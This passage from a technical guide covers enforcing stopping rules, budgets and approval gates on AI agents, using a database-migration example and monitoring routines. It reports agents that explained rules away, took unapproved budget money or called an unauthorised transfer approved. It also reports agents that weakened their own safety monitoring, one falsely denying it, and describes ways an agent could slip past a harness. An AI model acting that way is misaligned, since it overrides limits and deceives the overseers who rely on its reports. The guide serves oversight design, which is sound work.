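Sikaroudi tested this on an airline's rule that an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first refused to confirm and told the agent to get on with it. An ordinary agent went ahead without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks using GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs using Claude Haiku 5.5. With Concordat, both counts were zero, which was guaranteed because the same check for a "yes" controlled the tools and counted the violations. Success rates did not differ significantly, and costs were similar.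 The 50 GPT-4.1 tasks cost $3.47 with Concordat and $3.13 without it, and one round with Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $1.64 with it and $1.76 without.

The ordinary agent's violations were easy to miss. In one round with Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent skipped the confirmation in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave 8 of them full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

Even with the rule enforced from outside, the prompt still had to cover what the agent should do when it couldn't make a change. Claude Haiku 5.5 often gave up at that point and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the agent with enforcement made fewer transfers than the ordinary agent. But the model had changed too, so the test can't show how much the instructions helped.

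When an agent starts a helper, Concordat also takes the helper's allowance out of the main agent's budget. Otherwise, an agent with a $30 limit could give each helper another $30, and total spending could far exceed the limit. If the database agent has $30 and gives a helper $10 to sort out the date formats, it has $20 left. Its steps can be split in the same way.

Version 0.0.3 wrongly accepted negative amounts in this calculation. An agent with $30 that gave a helper −$10 would have ended up with 30 − (−10) = $40. The same version also let runs continue after their dollar budget ran out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. The library still has no data on model prices, so the developer's own code has to report the spending. Developers who write a budget limit should test it with negative amounts and check that a run stops when the money is gone.

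### The database task's rule

The pseudocode below expresses the database task's limits and gates in a form a harness could apply. The company used its rehearsals to choose `STALL_LIMIT`, the limit on steps without progress.

```
before each model turn, until the switch begins:
    if steps_used >= 50:                     stop("out of steps")
    if dollars_used + dearest_turn > 25:     stop("out of money")
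    if still copying and
       steps_without_progress >= STALL_LIMIT: stop("no progress")
    if copying is done and
       steps_since_copying >= 10:            stop("no match in time")
    if the agent reports it cannot finish:   stop("agent")

before each tool call:
    if it writes to the old database:        block it; ask a person
    if it is the first write to the new database
       and any required tool fails its test: stop("tool gate")
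    if 1,000 records are copied and the trial has not passed:
        if the trial records match:          mark the trial passed
        else if trial_repeats < 2:           block it; delete the trial

copy; show the differences
        else:                                stop("trial gate")
    if it is the switch:
        if the owner has not approved by 04:30: stop("no approval")
        if compare_all() is not FULL_MATCH:  stop("switch gate")
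        run the switch script; if it fails:  stop("switch failed")

stop(reason):
    allow no new calls; wait for running calls to end
    if the new database has accepted a customer's change:
        finish the switch
    else:
        restore the old connection; delete the copy
    record the reason; notify the owner
```

The limits of 50 steps and $25 leave the reserve for the switch. Before checking the spending limit, the harness adds the cost of the most expensive turn so far to the amount spent, to leave room for the next turn. It runs the final comparison after the approval arrives. If the comparison crashes or times out, the harness does not count it as a full match, and the switch doesn't happen.

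This code has to run somewhere the agent can't edit it. The harness should also hold the only password that can redirect the live service, and the agent's account on the old database should be read-only. Otherwise the agent could write a script that connects to either database directly, and the harness would receive only a harmless-looking request to run a script.

### When the written condition is wrong

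A harness applies its stopping condition whether or not the condition makes sense in a given case. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of five useless results in tests where the search tool recovered after at most three failures. When they tried a tool that recovered after five, the rule forced agents to answer just before the tool started working again. Success with that tool fell by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

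A condition can also be too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues had a language model write some of AgentSpec's rules. The model turned an instruction not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. It also turned a traffic law that limits speed in fog and rain into a limit that applied only in the fast lane. AgentSpec would enforce both rules as written.

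People make such mistakes too. He and colleagues spent a few hours turning each set of policies into formal rules, then found while checking their results that some rules were wrong and others were missing. They corrected the rules, and Soteria's 100% compliance is measured against the corrected set. Concordat's test for consent looks for the word "yes" or a close variant, so it would accept "yes, but not that one".

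A designer can catch some of these errors by writing two test runs for every rule, one that it must stop and one that it must allow. For example, a test run in which the agent waters a houseplant would have shown that the ban on pouring was too broad. Ideally, someone other than the rule's author should write the tests.

However, tests cover only the situations someone has thought of. Suppose the new database closes for maintenance at one o'clock every night, and the agent is copying records when it closes. Every write fails, the count of matching records stops rising, and the harness ends the run a few steps before the database reopens. The designer could set the harness not to count steps during maintenance, but only if they knew about the maintenance beforehand.

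## Detecting drift past the limits

Drift means continuing past a limit, or moving it, without a decision by whoever has authority over it. It can happen even if a harness ends every run exactly at its limit, because people can raise the limit and some rules have to stay in the prompt, where only the agent applies them. In the database task, one such rule is to stop if two customer records seem to belong to the same person.

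### Four routes past a limit

An agent's working context is the text its model receives at a given step. Harnesses often shorten this text when a run gets long, which can stop a rule from working.

| Route | Example in the database task | Evidence in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues although the condition is met | It notes that two records seem to belong to the same person, and keeps copying | The agent's note, followed by more tool calls |
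| The agent reinterprets the condition | It decides that the rule covers only records with identical names | An explanation that narrows the rule, followed by calls that fit the narrower version |
| The rule drops out of the working context | The harness replaces the first 30 steps with a summary that omits the rule | The rule's text in the model's input at step 30 but not at step 31 |
| People raise the limit | After several harmless stops, someone raises the stall limit from 8 steps to 12, then to 20 | Nothing unusual in the runs, but a series of edits to the settings |

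The repair depends on how the drift happens. If the agent notices the condition and carries on, the harness needs to enforce the rule, provided a program can check it. If the agent reinterprets the rule, the rule needs a tighter definition. If the rule gets lost, the harness needs to insert its text again at every step. Changing the agent won't help if people keep raising the limit.

The first three routes can produce identical tool calls, so it is easy to choose the wrong repair. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that depart from their instructions, agents that overlook something earlier in the run, and agents whose input lacks information they need. Telling these apart is hard, and GPT-5.1, the best of the models asked to diagnose the paper's sets of failed runs, was right 18% of the time. The paper's own tool, which first turns the log into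 a graph of steps, was right 28 to 54% of the time on runs with deliberately injected faults. A harness can make diagnosis much easier by saving the model's complete input at every step, so that a program can check whether the input contained the rule when the agent broke it.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe a run in which an instruction stopped having any effect. They gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness, and had another model label the failures from the logs and files. In this run, the instructions told the agent, running qwen3.7-max, to save a preliminary answer as soon as it had a first result. The agent got a usable result from a simulation, then decided that the simulation's measure was flawed. It wrote a second version, found it too slow and began to simplify it. The run ended after about 27 minutes with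 no answer saved.

Each change was reasonable by itself. It's unclear from the published account whether the instruction was still in the model's input by then, so this could be the first route or the third. Fei and colleagues found this kind of gradual straying from the goal in 62 of 800 runs. Far more often, in 660 runs, they found something closer to the first route, where the agent identified a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the conclusion without fixing it. This resembles the behavior of the agents that judged a search tool useless and kept using it, although a flaw in a research report isn't a stopping condition.

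### Do agents escalate as people do?

If agents are prone to escalation of commitment for the same reasons as people, a designer can borrow the remedies that work on people, such as handing the decision to someone new. (For an agent, that might be a fresh copy of the model that knows the state of the task but not its history.)

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested one OpenAI model, o4-mini, for escalation of commitment. They adapted a classic business exercise in which an executive invests in one of two divisions, learns how it performed, and then divides a second sum between them. In the original experiment, people put the most into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

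The model did the opposite in the first of four studies. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if it had made the first investment, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, and it supported the plan in none of 500 trials. (The other figures in this study are hard to interpret, because the paper labels them all as support for escalation, even when the vice-president was proposing to move the money elsewhere.)

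The third study had two copies of the model discuss a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of cases when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. This would worry anyone who has agents check each other's work, but the paper's figures conflict. It reports that the two groups gave one division an average of 46.2% and 99.2% of the money. That would make about 73% overall, but the paper gives the overall average as 48.7%. The group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, so they may be a copying error. The escalation rates could still be right, but someone should repeat the study before designers rely on it.

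In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and whose stock options were tied to it. The prompt added a divorce and a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but the useful comparison would have been the same decision without the backstory. The model might also have favoured the division because it was playing its part well.

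So o4-mini didn't escalate under the conditions that most reliably produce escalation in people, but it did escalate under others that are harder to interpret. It is also an old model now.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) repeated a different experiment on five models, a game in which a player has 300 rounds to fill nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each net holds only one kind, so switching to a better offer means losing whatever is already in the net. The offers sometimes jump, which often makes switching the better choice despite that loss. The persistence score measures how large the advantage of switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player scores zero, and one who holds on too long scores higher.

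| Player | Average persistence score | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Three of the five models differed clearly from people, though not all in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its catch in only 10 of 40 games, and once in each. Centaur switched too readily.

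The two models that resembled people may have done so for other reasons. Qwen3 32B also chose worse offers than people when it did switch, so Molinaro and colleagues attributed its score to generally poor play. Gemini 2.5 Pro played well, but the human results were public and it may have been trained on them. An agent may therefore persist like a person for a different reason, and a remedy that works on people may not work on it.

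A designer can test directly whether past spending affects the agent. The company could restore the same half-finished copy many times, with the same steps and money remaining, and change only the amount the agent is told it has already spent, say $5 or $20. If the agent gives up less often when told the larger figure, past spending is influencing it.

### When a rule is in the way

Other experiments test whether agents break rules to finish a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The differences between versions imply that 18 of those runs were in versions that permitted the shortcut, so not all 86 were violations.

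Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Of the changes to the task, blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points, and describing the task as critical made no difference.

A closer review confirmed that 83 of the cases were shortcuts towards the task's goal. In 74 of them the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limit. Some agents then explained the limit away. One took money from another team's budget without approval and wrote that the finance department would reconcile it later. Another described an unauthorised transfer as approved. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked procedure as the agent that took the budget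 money, but it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Agents seem less likely to take the shortcut when they have an approved way to give up. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report the obstacle. Reminding them of the policy, or stating the limit in the prompt, had the same effect. The database agent already has a way to give up, because the harness stops the run if the agent reports that it cannot finish.

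Agents doing real work have reinterpreted instructions too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, without any worse motive, but it had no satisfying explanation, and the cause was still unknown when Zorz (2026) covered the disclosure in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

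Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, since OpenAI's agents may have completed an enormous number of tasks without doing it. They do show that the log itself needs protection. Software outside the agent's control should record whether monitoring ran throughout, and the company should investigate any gap, even if the agent has an innocent explanation.

### Stopping too soon

An agent can also give up when no stopping condition applies. Fei and colleagues call this premature termination and define it as giving up at the first sign of difficulty. They found it in 129 of 800 runs (16.1%). The rate ranged from 6 in 100 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44 in 100 for GPT-5 mini. These labels are less certain than those for faults that leave a clear trace in the files, because the labelling model had to judge the agent's reasoning.

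In one case, qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds into a task with a four-hour limit. It had written a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no code. It then said it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction, but no human was taking part to give one. In another run, which Fei and colleagues classify separately, the same model started a long calculation in the background and asked what the user would like to do next. The harness treated this as the end of the run and killed the calculation.

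Fei and colleagues also counted runs in which the agent kept going down a dead end. Across the eight models, those with more dead ends mostly had more early stops too. Qwen3.7-max kept going down a dead end in 28 runs and stopped too soon in 23, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 dead ends and 7 early stops. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with few early stops but 21 dead ends. The two faults therefore don't seem to be opposite ends of one scale, and an instruction to be more persistent might add dead ends without removing many early stops.

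Premature stops are easy to find if the harness records why each run ended. The company should look for runs that ended with the task unfinished, no limit reached and no obstacle reported. In the database task, the agent might finish the trial copy at two in the morning, report that it went well and wait for a reply. The harness could reply once, telling the agent to continue or name an obstacle. Before the switch, the harness should accept any obstacle the agent names.

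### How a tighter limit can backfire

Suppose the company lowers the limit on ordinary spending from $25 to $20. At 50 cents a step, $20 pays for 40 steps, but a normal run reaches the switch gate at about step 45. The harness will now stop good runs before they reach the gate. The gate's record may even improve, because fewer bad copies will reach it.

The agent may also change its behaviour if it can see that little money is left. For example, it might abandon the date conversion after one failed attempt when a second would have worked. Fei and colleagues ran every task under fixed time and token budgets, and could not rule out that this pressure contributed to premature termination. They didn't vary the budgets, so the effect is plausible but unproven. A company can test for it by running the same rehearsals with two different budgets and comparing how often the agent gives up.

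Tightening a limit can also cause the opposite fault. If a lower limit makes it impossible to finish in the approved way, some agents will stop and others will look for a shortcut, as they did when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure. A company that tightens one limit should therefore watch the rates of early stops and violations under all the others.

### A monitoring routine

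Airlines search flight-recorder data for approaches that broke a limit, including those that ended in a normal landing. Without such data, nobody would know how rarely crews go around from unstable approaches. A company that runs the same kind of task regularly can review its agents in a similar way, perhaps monthly. The reviewer should be someone who isn't responsible for the deadlines.

**Compliance.** For each rule, the reviewer calculates

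compliance rate = runs that stopped ÷ runs in which the stopping condition was met

The harness has to determine whether the condition was met. If a measurement is missing and the default is to stop, the harness treats the condition as met. For a rule that only the agent can apply, the company can plant test cases. For example, it might add two records for the same person to a rehearsal database each month and see whether the agent stops.

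The reviewer should calculate the compliance rate against the original limit as well as the current one. Suppose that 20 runs in a month go eight steps without progress, and 9 of those reach twelve. With the stall limit at eight, the harness stops all 20. If someone raises the limit to twelve, the harness stops only 9 of the 20, so compliance is still 100% against the current limit but 45% against the original. The higher limit may be an improvement, but someone should have decided that based on evidence.

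**Near-limit runs** come close to a limit without reaching it, such as those that go six or seven steps without progress when the limit is eight. A growing number may be an early sign that the tasks are getting harder or the agent is getting worse. If many runs reach seven steps and hardly any reach eight, the agent may have found a way to reset the count, for example by copying one easy record whenever it gets stuck. The reviewer should read a few of these runs in full.

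**Overrides.** The reviewer reads every override form and checks whether the hazard was real. A recurring reason needs a permanent fix. For example, if the old database's disk nearly fills up during three moves in a row, the company should check disk space before it starts a run. A rising number of approvals isn't evidence that the overrides are safe, since people who approve many requests become less careful.

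The record of changes to limits should include the old and new values, who made each change, when, and on what evidence. It also needs to cover changes that loosen a rule without altering its stated limit. For example, if someone edits the comparison script to ignore blank fields, the switch gate's condition, "all records match", becomes easier to satisfy even though its wording is the same. A new model, a new prompt or a different way of shortening the working context can have a similar effect.

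The reviewer should count premature stops too, or an agent that gives up at the first difficulty will have an excellent compliance rate.

### When success rises and compliance falls

Suppose the company moves 100 databases each quarter, and 20 of the copies fail the comparison at the switch gate. The other 80 moves succeed. In the first quarter, a service owner overrides the gate once and nothing goes wrong. Other owners hear about it, and overrides become more common. Of every five overridden switches, four work and one loses orders.

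| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that failed the comparison | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Runs stopped | 19 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Overrides that worked | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Overrides that lost orders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compliance rate | 95% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Success rate for all 100 runs | 81% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Combined value of the 20 runs | −285 | −940 | −1,250 | −1,675 |

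The last row uses the invented units from the threshold calculation. A successful switch gains a net 95, a harmful one loses 905, and stopping loses 20. The success rate rises every quarter because stopped runs and harmful switches both count equally as failures. A manager who saw only the success rate would conclude that the gate had been holding the company back.

The success rate could look even better at first. If customers take a few weeks to notice missing orders, all 15 overrides in the fourth quarter will initially count as successes, and the company will report 95%. Individual owners won't see much wrong either, since someone who overrides the gate once has an 80% chance of causing no problems.

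The fall from 19 stops to 16 could be chance, but a fall to 10 almost certainly wouldn't be. Before a fall that large happens, the company can read the four override forms from the second quarter and check whether each one describes a real hazard. If they don't, it should stop accepting such overrides.

The owners may also be right that the gate is too strict. The switch gate's threshold is a success rate of 88.5%, so if the true success rate of overridden switches were 95%, the company should loosen the condition. The year's 30 overrides are too few to settle this, since 24 successes mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The company could get a better estimate by rehearsing the switch with mismatched copies on duplicate databases, where a failure wouldn't lose any orders.
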